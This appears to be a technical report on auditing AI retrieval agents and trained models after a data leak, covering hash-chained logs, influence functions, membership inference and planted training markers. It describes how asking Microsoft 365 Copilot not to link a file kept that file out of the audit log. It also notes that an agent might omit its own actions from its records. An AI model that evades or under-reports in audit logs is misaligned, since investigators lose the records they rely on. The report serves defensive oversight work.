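Standards for such records are at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out a possible NIST project and ask how agents can keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie those actions to a human's authorisation. The project would exclude retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved passages to a prompt. It might therefore exclude a simple tool that answers questions by searching Harbour's index, but could cover an agent that searches the same index and then acts on the results. According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency has since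 released a summary of the comments it received and is still taking more. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, which the page uses where the earlier paper had "AI".) NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that the agency is also developing versions of its control catalogue for systems with one or several agents.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), which defines a data format for an agent's sessions and messages, is also a draft, and neither is an adopted standard.

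### Detecting changes to the log

Someone who leaks a document may also try to edit the log. AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Hash chaining is one way to detect changes. A hash function such as SHA-256 converts any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a different one.

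Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana's agent received H-017 | None | a41c |
| 2 | Dana's agent received H-112 | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | Omar's agent received H-112 | 7be0 | c95d |

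If someone edits entry 2 to replace H-112 with H-300, its hash changes to, say, 13f8. Entry 3 still contains 7be0, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find a mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose hash is a41c.

A more careful editor would also put 13f8 in entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3, but no later entry contains the old value, so the chain passes the check. For the same reason, someone can alter or delete the last entry without breaking any link. To catch this, the lab has to store the latest hash, c95d, somewhere the editor can't reach. If it does so every hour, the only entries an editor can rewrite undetected are those added since the last copy.

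NIST's suggested protections include keeping records on a separate system, writing them to media that nobody can overwrite, and signing hashes with a secret key. It also suggests limiting which administrators can manage the log, since some of them may be audited. Sharif's format allows signatures and timestamps from an outside authority.

Hash chaining can't detect an event that the system never recorded. If the system fails to log Omar's lookup, the chain ends at entry 2 and passes every check. Hash chaining also can't detect an entry that was wrong when it was recorded, such as one that attributes Omar's lookup to Dana.

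The lab can make missing entries less likely by having the retrieval service write a record before it releases any passages, and withhold them if it can't. A second record can add the answer later. Sharif requires systems to log some decisions, such as refusals, in advance, because a record written afterwards can't prove that a check took place before the action. However, staff lose access to Harbour whenever the log fails. NIST lets each organisation choose how to respond to a logging failure, and its examples range from overwriting the oldest records to shutting the system down.

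The retrieval service should write these records itself, because a faulty or manipulated agent could leave things out. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise separate the store of records from the agent, since an agent's record of its own actions can't by itself prove to a third party what the agent did.

### Lookups missing from Copilot's log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could use a file without identifying it in the audit log. Normally, when he asked for a summary of a file, the log showed that Copilot had opened it. When he asked Copilot not to link to the file, he still got the summary, but the log didn't show which file Copilot had used. He reported in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the method worked on any file, including those the user had never opened through Copilot. He had noticed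 the problem by chance while testing his company's software, so ordinary users could also have triggered it without meaning to.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft on 4 July. By 10 July, Copilot's behavior had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the company as trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft later told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August. By his account, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because the flaw was not "critical" and customers didn't have to install anything. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

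The gap was at least a year old by then. Michael Bargury, co-founder of another security company, had shown it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*. The OECD's incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), describes no specific harm. But this is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because investigators would have used the missing records to find it.

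*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes an independent test that suggests the fix works. The tester asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the log included the files Copilot had used. But the fix can't fill in earlier records, so a company investigating a leak from June 2025 can't assume that nobody used Copilot to read a file just because the file is missing from the log. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, since it would have preserved the incomplete entries as the system wrote them.

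Korman doesn't identify the cause, but the behavior suggests that the log entry depended on the reference in Copilot's answer. If so, a lab could avoid the problem by recording each passage when the system retrieves it, whether or not the model cites it.

Copilot's logs had other gaps before and after this one. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024), the field for files and other resources was empty when people asked Copilot about meetings or video transcripts, until Microsoft changed this in 2024.

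The later case involved Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026) reports that four types of administrative change went unrecorded from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation log and published the new version. An outsider could then have questioned the agent anonymously. Those questions would have left no ordinary Copilot record either, because Copilot logs an interaction only if the user has logged in.

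Microsoft fixed all four by early October, but two were missing again in Knowles's tests in November. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, but Knowles still found that the two events were not logged consistently.

A lab should test its log regularly. A test account could fetch a known document every day, sometimes with unusual instructions such as "don't link to the file", and a program could check that the right entry appears. The lab could also compare the number of searches the index ran with the number logged.

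### Investigating a leak

On 1 September 2026, someone posts one of Harbour's results on a public forum. Investigators ask who received any of the project's 400 documents in the previous 90 days. In SQL, a common language for searching databases, the query might be:

```sql
SELECT person, agent, task, document_id, version,
       passage_id, permission_rule, time, answer_id
FROM lookup_log
WHERE document_id IN (SELECT id FROM harbour_documents)
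  AND outcome = 'returned'
  AND time >= '2026-06-03'
  AND time <  '2026-09-01';
```

The `harbour_documents` list has to include the identifiers of every known copy. If the lab tags summaries and memories with their sources, investigators should also add the identifiers of any that draw on Harbour.

The log returns entries for 7 people and 23 documents. Five of the people are current members of Harbour. The sixth is Dana, whose entries all date from before she left the project on 15 June. The seventh is Omar, who has never worked on Harbour. His entries show that a colleague had shared a design note with him by name, so the lab now knows to remove that permission.

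| Result | What investigators can infer | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 7 people appear | The system sent Harbour text to each person's account or agent | Some of them never read it |
| The other 593 staff don't appear | The log has no Harbour lookup for them in this period | They heard about it from someone, or the log missed a lookup |
| 23 documents appear | At least one passage from each left the index | Nobody received the rest of the document |
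| The other 377 documents don't appear | The log has no lookup of them in this period | Someone opened them in their original folder, or looked them up earlier |

The seven people in the result may each have received only some of the 23 documents. The individual entries show which of the 161 possible combinations of person and document occurred.

Document versions can narrow the search further. Suppose the forum post includes a failure rate that a Harbour member added to H-112 on 20 July, creating version 4. The log shows that only Omar and one Harbour member received the passage with that figure. Dana's last lookup was in June, so she didn't get it through the index, unless the log is incomplete. Investigators should start by interviewing Omar and the Harbour member who received the passage, but the log doesn't show that either of them leaked it. The person who wrote the figure also knew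 it and may not appear in the log.

How much a person's absence from the log proves depends on how the log fails. If it misses 2 percent of lookups at random, someone who made one Harbour lookup has a 2 percent chance of not appearing, and someone who made three has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance. But those figures don't apply to a flaw like Copilot's, because anyone who knew about it could have kept all their lookups out of the log.

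A search may return a passage that doesn't influence the answer. Investigators can't rely on citations to tell whether it did, because a citation can look correct without reflecting how the model produced its answer, according to research cited by Tavakoli and Sanderson. Investigators can read the stored answer to see whether it contains the leaked result. If it does, they can run the same question several times with and without the Harbour passage, using the same version of the model. If the result appears only with the passage, the passage was probably its source. Investigators also need to know whether the search tool displayed the passages, because Omar could have read the result there even if the model didn't use it.

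The log can't show what happened after the lookup. Omar might have copied the answer into his notes, photographed his screen or told a friend. Records from messaging and file-sharing systems may reveal some of this. NIST also suggests comparing audit records with records of physical access. If the log shows a lookup by Omar's account from an office computer on a day when he didn't enter the building, someone else may have used his account. The catalogue recommends that organisations get legal advice before combining logs with personnel information such as past policy violations.

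The query also misses anything a model revealed from its weights, because such an answer involves no lookup.

### Looking for unusual lookups

The lab could also search the log for warning signs before a leak becomes public. These might include a sudden rise in Dana's lookups just before she changes team, or repeated questions about Harbour after she left. AU-6 requires organisations to review audit records for inappropriate or unusual activity, and AU-7 suggests using data mining to help.

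There is little public evidence on how well recording lookups works for retrieval systems. NIST's controls don't include detection rates. Pistachio, which sells monitoring software, quotes a customer whose alerts caught departing employees forwarding company data to personal accounts. But a testimonial doesn't show how many cases the software missed or how many of its alerts were false.

False alarms could be the main difficulty. The invented lab's staff make 12,000 lookups a day. Suppose one lookup a month is part of a leak, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of harmless lookups. The detector would raise about 120 false alarms a day, or 4,000 for each real case it caught. If the lab instead checked only the 100 lookups a day that return material from restricted projects, it would get about one false alarm a day. This would miss suspicious searches that return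 nothing, so the lab could add a separate rule for questions that mention a restricted project by name.

### The log as a store of secrets

A complete log contains many of the secrets it helps protect. Dana's question reveals that Harbour's long runs fail, and the stored answer may explain why. An engineer who reads the log to fix a bug in the agent could learn both without being on any of Harbour's ACLs. Deleting the project from the index would not remove these entries from the log.

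Microsoft's main audit log identifies each Copilot prompt and response by number but omits the text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says this is deliberate, for privacy and security. The text is in separate compliance records. Some that Office 365 for IT Pros examined contained a list of the files Copilot had consulted and the conversation in Base64, an encoding anyone can easily reverse. A company therefore has to protect both sets of records. Even without the text, file names and times can reveal who is working on what.

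Logs can also create legal risk. The law firm Redgrave warns, according to Office 365 for IT Pros, that if a log shows Copilot opened a file while answering someone, the other side in a lawsuit could demand the file, even if Copilot used it only briefly.

Sharif's format can store hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs in place of the text. The lab can then keep the text elsewhere and delete it later without changing the log entry or breaking the chain. Investigators who find a complete leaked answer can hash it and look for a match, but this fails if the leaker changed even one word. Hashes also protect short, predictable text only weakly. Someone who suspects that an answer was "Harbour failed" can hash that phrase and compare the result with the log. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

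The lab also has to decide how long to keep its records. AU-11 requires organisations to keep records long enough to support later investigations and meet legal requirements, but each organisation chooses the period. Microsoft keeps audit records for other companies' AI apps for 180 days. Under that limit, the record of a lookup Dana made in early March would be gone by mid-September, too early to help investigate a leak discovered in November.

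A reasonable compromise is to keep names, times, document versions and permission rules for several years, and the text of queries and answers for perhaps six months. Only a few investigators should be able to read the text, and the system should log their searches too. For a restricted project, the lab could encrypt the text with a separate key and require two people to approve each use. If investigators suspect a leak, they can preserve the relevant text before the six months run out.

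After the lab deletes Harbour's documents, the log entry for H-112, version 4, still shows who received it, but investigators can no longer check what it contained. The lab could keep one sealed copy of the project for as long as it keeps the log entries, but this would delay Harbour's full deletion until that period ends.

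## Tracing what a trained model has disclosed

When a model answers from its weights, the lab has no document lookup to record. Every training document helped set those weights, and no step in computing the answer corresponds to opening H-112, so investigators have to work from other records.

### The records a lab can keep

The data lineage entry for a training run should name the checkpoint it started from, every document used, with its version, and the model it produced. It should also list anything the lab later made from that model, such as a smaller model trained on its answers. A second record lists who could use each model and between which dates. A third holds the prompts and answers, and needs the same protection as a lookup log.

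Investigators can use these to establish what the model trained on, who could question it and what it replied. None of them records which training document a reply drew on. Scanning the answers can't show this either, as Bhatt and colleagues warned, because the same sentence could come from a restricted log, a published paper or the model's own reasoning.

### The forum post again

Suppose the lab had fine-tuned its model on the Harbour documents instead of indexing them. It copied the documents on 25 July and gave the new model to all 600 staff on 1 August. On 1 September, the same post appeared on the forum, including the 14 percent failure rate that a Harbour member had added to H-112 on 20 July.

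Investigators should start with the lineage. It lists version 4 of H-112, so the model could have learned the figure. If the lab had copied the documents on 15 July, the run would have used version 3, which lacks the figure. Investigators could then rule out the weights as the source, unless the figure appeared in another training document or the model could guess it.

The lineage also narrows the search to one model and 31 days. But at 12,000 questions a day, staff received 372,000 answers in that time, and any of them might contain the secret. Searching for "14 percent" would miss "about one run in seven". It would also miss a conversation in which someone asked whether the rate was above 10 percent, then whether it was below 15, and got "yes" both times. The search therefore has to cover whole conversations and match meaning as well as exact wording.

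The lab could have another model compare each conversation with a description of the finding. Suppose this model catches 90 percent of disclosures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other answers. Investigators would then have about 3,700 false alarms to read, which would take 124 hours at two minutes each. If they find 50 answers that give the figure, sent to 35 people, the model has probably missed five or six more.

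Some of the 50 may have nothing to do with training. The user may have typed the figure into the question, or the model may have found it with a search tool. Investigators can check both in the logs. To test for a lucky guess, they can ask the versions from before and after the Harbour training the same question many times and compare how often each gives the figure.

| Record | What it contains in this case | What it supports |
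|---|---|---|
| Lookup log, if Harbour was in an index | 7 people and 23 documents, with 2 people receiving the figure | The system sent identified text to these accounts |
| Access list for the trained model | 600 people | Any of them could have asked |
| Data lineage | H-112, version 4, in one training run | This model could have learned the figure |
| Prompt and answer log | 50 answers to 35 people | The model gave these accounts the figure |

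The answer log is good evidence of disclosure. If one of the 50 answers went to Omar on 9 August, the lab knows that the model sent him the figure, whichever document it came from. That is enough for the lab to remind him of his obligations and ask whom he told. The log is in one respect better evidence than a lookup, because a retrieved passage may not have appeared in the answer.

If the lineage is complete, the lab can use it to identify every model that trained on Harbour or descends from one that did, and limit its search to those models' conversations. But finding nothing in the conversations is weaker evidence that nothing was disclosed than finding no lookups, because a program can match a lookup's document identifier exactly, whereas a paraphrase has to be recognised.

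The lab may still need to know whether Omar's answer drew on a document he wasn't allowed to read, or which documents to leave out of the next training run. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes finding the training data that most influenced an output as a fundamental open problem. Its method trains the model slightly towards and away from the answer, then measures which training documents become easier or harder to predict.

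### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without H-112 and see whether the answer changes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give the standard formula, which can be written as

influence of *z* on *a* = −∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

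Here *z* is a training document and *a* is the answer under investigation.

- *L* is the loss, the model's prediction error on a text. It falls as the model gives the text a higher probability.
- ∇*L*(*z*) is the document's gradient, a list with one number for each weight. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on the document changes as that weight changes. ∇*L*(*a*) is the same list for the answer, and ᵀ means that the formula multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
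- *H* is the Hessian, a table describing how the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the document's pull on the weights into the distance they would actually move, given the pull of all the other documents.

A negative result means that giving the document more weight in training would lower the loss on the answer, making the answer more likely. For a model with a single weight, a gradient of 2 for the document, a gradient of 3 for the answer and a curvature of 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × 2 = −1.5. Removing the document from a training set of 40,000 reduces its weight by 1/40,000, so the loss on the answer would rise by 1.5/40,000, or about 0.00004. Investigators are usually looking for effects this small, spread over many documents.

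Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a large model. With 70 billion weights, *H* has 4.9 × 10²¹ entries and would fill about 10 billion terabytes at two bytes per entry. The gradients also take up too much space. Each one is 140 gigabytes, and the lab's 200 million tokens make about 390,000 passages of 512 tokens, so storing a gradient for every passage would take 55 petabytes. Practical methods compress the gradients, use a sample of their entries, or treat each layer separately and replace its part of *H* with two much smaller tables. The widely used EK-FAC method builds on the last approach.

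Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the best recent measurements in *dattri-LLM*. They trained three models on 512 passages from Wikipedia, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. This gave them the true effect of each omitted passage on the model's loss for 64 other texts. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the passages matched the ranking from retraining, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The time in brackets is the average for each of the 64 texts on one GPU, excluding the original training.

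| Method | 124 million weights | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (18 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled entries | 0.762 (0.4 s) | 0.639 (1.6 s) | 0.633 (2.7 s) |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 (0.3 s) | 0.434 (7 s) | 0.402 (54 s) |

AdamW-influence follows the training run step by step and accounts for how the training program turns gradients into weight changes. Its score of 0.633 on the largest model is useful, but the method could still often rank the wrong document first. The experiment was also much easier than an investigation, because it used only 512 short passages and one training pass through them.

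The software can handle larger models, but at that scale its developers measured only speed and memory use, not how well the rankings matched retraining. On a model with 72 billion weights, EK-FAC with compressed gradients processed 7.2 passages a second on four GPUs when explaining four texts. At that rate, comparing four of the lab's answers with all 40,000 documents would take about 15 hours.

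If 60 of Harbour's experiment logs report the same failure, removing any one of them hardly changes the model's answer, so each log has little influence even when measured by retraining the model without it. The lab could estimate the project's total influence by adding up the scores for all 400 documents. But Liu and colleagues removed one passage at a time, so their results don't show how accurate that total would be.

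The choice of method also affects the answer. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, some the models' internal states, and others embeddings or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well on how to rank the training documents, but agreement between types was low and varied with the task. Two investigators using different respectable methods could therefore name different documents as the source of Omar's answer. Such a ranking can suggest where to look, but the lab shouldn't discipline anyone based on it.

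### Matching the text

A cheaper approach is to search the training data for phrases from the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, do this for OLMo, a family of models whose full training data is public:

1. Before any search, the system sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words.
2. For each position in an answer, it looks up the longest run of words that also appears in the training data.
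3. It keeps the runs that are long and made of unusual words.
4. It fetches up to ten documents containing each run and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation.

Because of the sorting, each lookup takes about 40 steps, even though the data contains 4.6 trillion tokens. The system takes 4.5 seconds on average to trace an answer of about 460 tokens, using 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of disk and no GPU. A hypothetical lab with 200 million tokens could run it on far less hardware.

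It finds exact copies reliably, but a match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document. A phrase such as "loss diverged after warm-up" might appear in Harbour's logs and in those of ten other projects. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output. They tested relevance instead, and a model acting as judge rated 63 percent of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation.

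The method can't detect paraphrased disclosures. Suppose a Harbour log contains "runs with the old data mix fail after 40,000 steps", and the model tells Omar to "expect training to collapse around step 40k if you keep the previous blend". Both sentences disclose the same secret, but they share no phrase worth searching for.

Small edits to code can make its source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points below that of a competing method. Each new name broke the matching text into short pieces that many files shared, so the true source no longer came first. Research code would probably cause the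 same problem, since models often change names to fit the user's project.

Comparing embeddings would catch more paraphrases. But an embedding search finds documents on the same subject as the answer, whether or not the model learned anything from them.

### Testing whether a model saw a document

Suppose the lab finds a model with no recorded lineage, perhaps one that a researcher fine-tuned and left on a shared server. Before searching its conversations, the lab needs to know whether the model was trained on Harbour. The lab can try to establish this from the model's behavior using membership inference, which works because models tend to predict texts they were trained on a little better than similar texts they weren't.

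The tests can work well on fine-tuned models. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the model with its version before fine-tuning. They look only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong, and check whether fine-tuning still made the correct token more likely. The score is the total of the increases in the correct tokens' log probability divided by the total of the decreases. For example, increases of 0.9 and 0.5 and a decrease of 0.2 give a score of 7. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text.

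Each test runs the text once through each of the two models. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of texts that were not in the training data, the method detected 99.0 percent of the news passages used to fine-tune all the weights of Llama 2 7B. It detected only 17.6 percent when the researchers trained an adapter instead.

False positives matter more than these figures suggest. Suppose someone fine-tuned all the weights of the abandoned model on Harbour's 400 documents, and the lab tests all 40,000 of its documents. The test correctly flags 396 from Harbour and wrongly flags another 396 from the remaining 39,600, so any single flag has a 50 percent chance of being wrong. The overall pattern is still clear, because the test flags 99 percent of Harbour's documents and 1 percent of the rest. Even if the fine-tuning had used an adapter, the test would flag about 70 Harbour documents, compared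 with the four expected by chance. The lab could reasonably conclude that the model was trained on Harbour, but not that it was trained on H-112 in particular.

That conclusion assumes that the false positive rate is the same for Harbour as for other projects, and this assumption could easily be wrong. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier benchmark that compared old Wikipedia articles, which models had trained on, with recent ones. A simple word-counting program that never used the model identified 94.7 percent of the training articles, with 5 percent false positives, because the two sets differed in their wording. Harbour's vocabulary could skew a test's results in the same way.

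To avoid the problem, Wang and colleagues took models partway through training and compared texts the models had already been trained on with texts due later in the same shuffled order. They tried six common tests on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none did significantly better than chance. Each text had appeared at most once in training, among a vast number of others. If the lab adds Harbour to its main training run, it should expect results more like these than like those for fine-tuning.

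A stronger test takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 comparison models for each attack, some on data that included a given text and some on data that didn't. They report the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, where 0.5 is guessing. Under realistic conditions, this probability stayed below 0.7 for models with up to about 1 billion weights, and was 0.553 for the largest model. At the invented lab, repeating the document training 128 times would take about 37,000 GPU-hours, or 24 days on 64 GPUs.

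Single facts are harder to test for than whole passages. In *EL-MIA* (2025), which tests for individual sensitive details, the best method scored 57.9 on a model with 410 million weights, compared with 50 for guessing.

Near-copies cause another kind of false positive. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag close neighbours of a training example as training data. A model that trained on the monthly staff report, which repeats one of Harbour's findings, might test positive for the original Harbour log.

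Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider can never reliably limit a membership inference test's false positives, because that requires knowing how the model would behave if it hadn't trained on the document. A model that had never seen the Harry Potter books would still assign their text a higher probability than the same text about a boy called Leo Osborne, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. A lab is better placed because it may be able to train the comparison model, but if it has the records to do that properly, it probably doesn't need the test.

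Like all these tests, the probes that Goel and colleagues used to detect texts after unlearning concern what a model trained on, and can't show what it told anyone.

### Planting markers

The lab can get a reliable false positive rate if it prepares before training. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that uses random markers:

1. Write a set of equally plausible markers, such as 1,000 random run numbers for an experiment that never took place.
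2. Choose one at random, put it in a Harbour document and keep the other 999 secret.
3. After training, measure the model's loss on all 1,000 and rank them from lowest to highest.
4. Conclude that the model trained on the marker only if it is among the first *k*.

Because the lab chose the marker at random, a model that has never been exposed to it has at most a *k*/1,000 chance of ranking it in the first *k* places. Requiring the marker to come first therefore limits the false positive rate to 0.1 percent, and the lab doesn't have to know anything else about the model. If the lab tests the model this way for 100 projects, it should expect 0.1 false positives in total.

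The guarantee depends on the marker appearing only where the lab put it. If someone copies the run number into the staff report, a positive result may only mean that the model trained on the report. The marker also has to affect the model enough to be detected, and a single number in a single document may not.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, measured how much repetition a marker needs. They invented a dish called Heritage Pie, wrote documents giving its country of origin and ingredients, and added these documents to the training data of a model with 160 million weights. They compared the model's loss on the invented facts with its loss on 1,000 altered versions, such as one that changed the country of origin from Argentina to France. With 256 documents, less than 0.1 percent of the training data, the loss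 was reliably lower on the original facts, regardless of the documents' length. The effect was weaker with larger training sets.

Invented facts are more practical than random numbers because the lab can test for them by asking ordinary questions, even after further training. Cui and colleagues used a threshold that about one in 20 models not trained on the facts would pass by chance. A lab testing for 100 projects would expect about five false positives at that threshold, so it should set a stricter one. It also has to keep a list of the invented facts, or its own researchers may mistake them for real results.

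Another option is to mark the wording of real documents. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model paraphrases each document several times and one paraphrase is selected, using a separate model to check that it is about as predictable as the original. The lab would train on the selected version and withhold the original. If a model later predicts the selected versions unusually well compared with the originals, it probably trained on them. The method detected sets of 500 short documents after a model with 410 million weights had trained on 5 billion tokens, and produced no false positives. It tests the set as a whole and can't identify a single document.

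Markers can therefore fill a gap in the lineage, for example by revealing that an unlabelled model was trained on Harbour. They are less useful for identifying who leaked. If the forum post repeated an invented fact that appeared only in H-112, investigators would know that the information came from H-112. But any of the 600 staff could have got the same fact from the model.

### What to record before training

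Most of these methods need material that exists only while the lab is preparing or running the training.

| Record | Use after a leak | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every document and version in the run | Establishing what the model could have learned | Staff edit and delete documents |
| Order of the documents, settings and checkpoints | Retraining without a document, or running a fair membership test | Labs discard checkpoints, and the order may be random |
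| Compressed gradients | Estimating influence | Recalculating them needs the original text and checkpoints |
| Markers, with the unused alternatives | Showing that a model trained on a project | The random choice has to come first |
| Which model wrote each piece of generated training text | Finding descendants of the model | The text itself may give no sign of its origin |
| Model version and user for each answer | Narrowing the search of conversations | Nobody can add missing entries reliably |

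Liu and colleagues' software can save the gradients during an ordinary training run and label each one with a hash of the text it came from, so that investigators can find it later regardless of the order of the documents. With the compression from the speed test, the gradients for the lab's 390,000 passages would need about 1.8 terabytes for one pass, instead of 55 petabytes. However, the same compression lowered EK-FAC's match with retraining from 0.402 to 0.303 on the model with 7 billion weights.

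Keeping these records can conflict with deletion. Matching text requires a copy of the training documents, so a lab that deletes Harbour completely can no longer compare old answers with it. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning has this problem, since deleting an agent also deletes the snapshot of its training files. A lab can instead keep a list of document identifiers, versions and hashes, which is small and doesn't contain the text. The list is enough to show which models trained on Harbour and to confirm that a surviving copy of H-112 is the version they used. A lab that wants to estimate influence or match text later has to keep more, and should protect it as carefully as the project itself.

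The answer log also has to cover every way of running the model. If a researcher copies a checkpoint to another machine and questions it there, the 372,000 logged answers won't include those conversations, and the search could miss the one that led to the forum post. The lab should keep Harbour-trained weights on servers that log every request, and record each copy.
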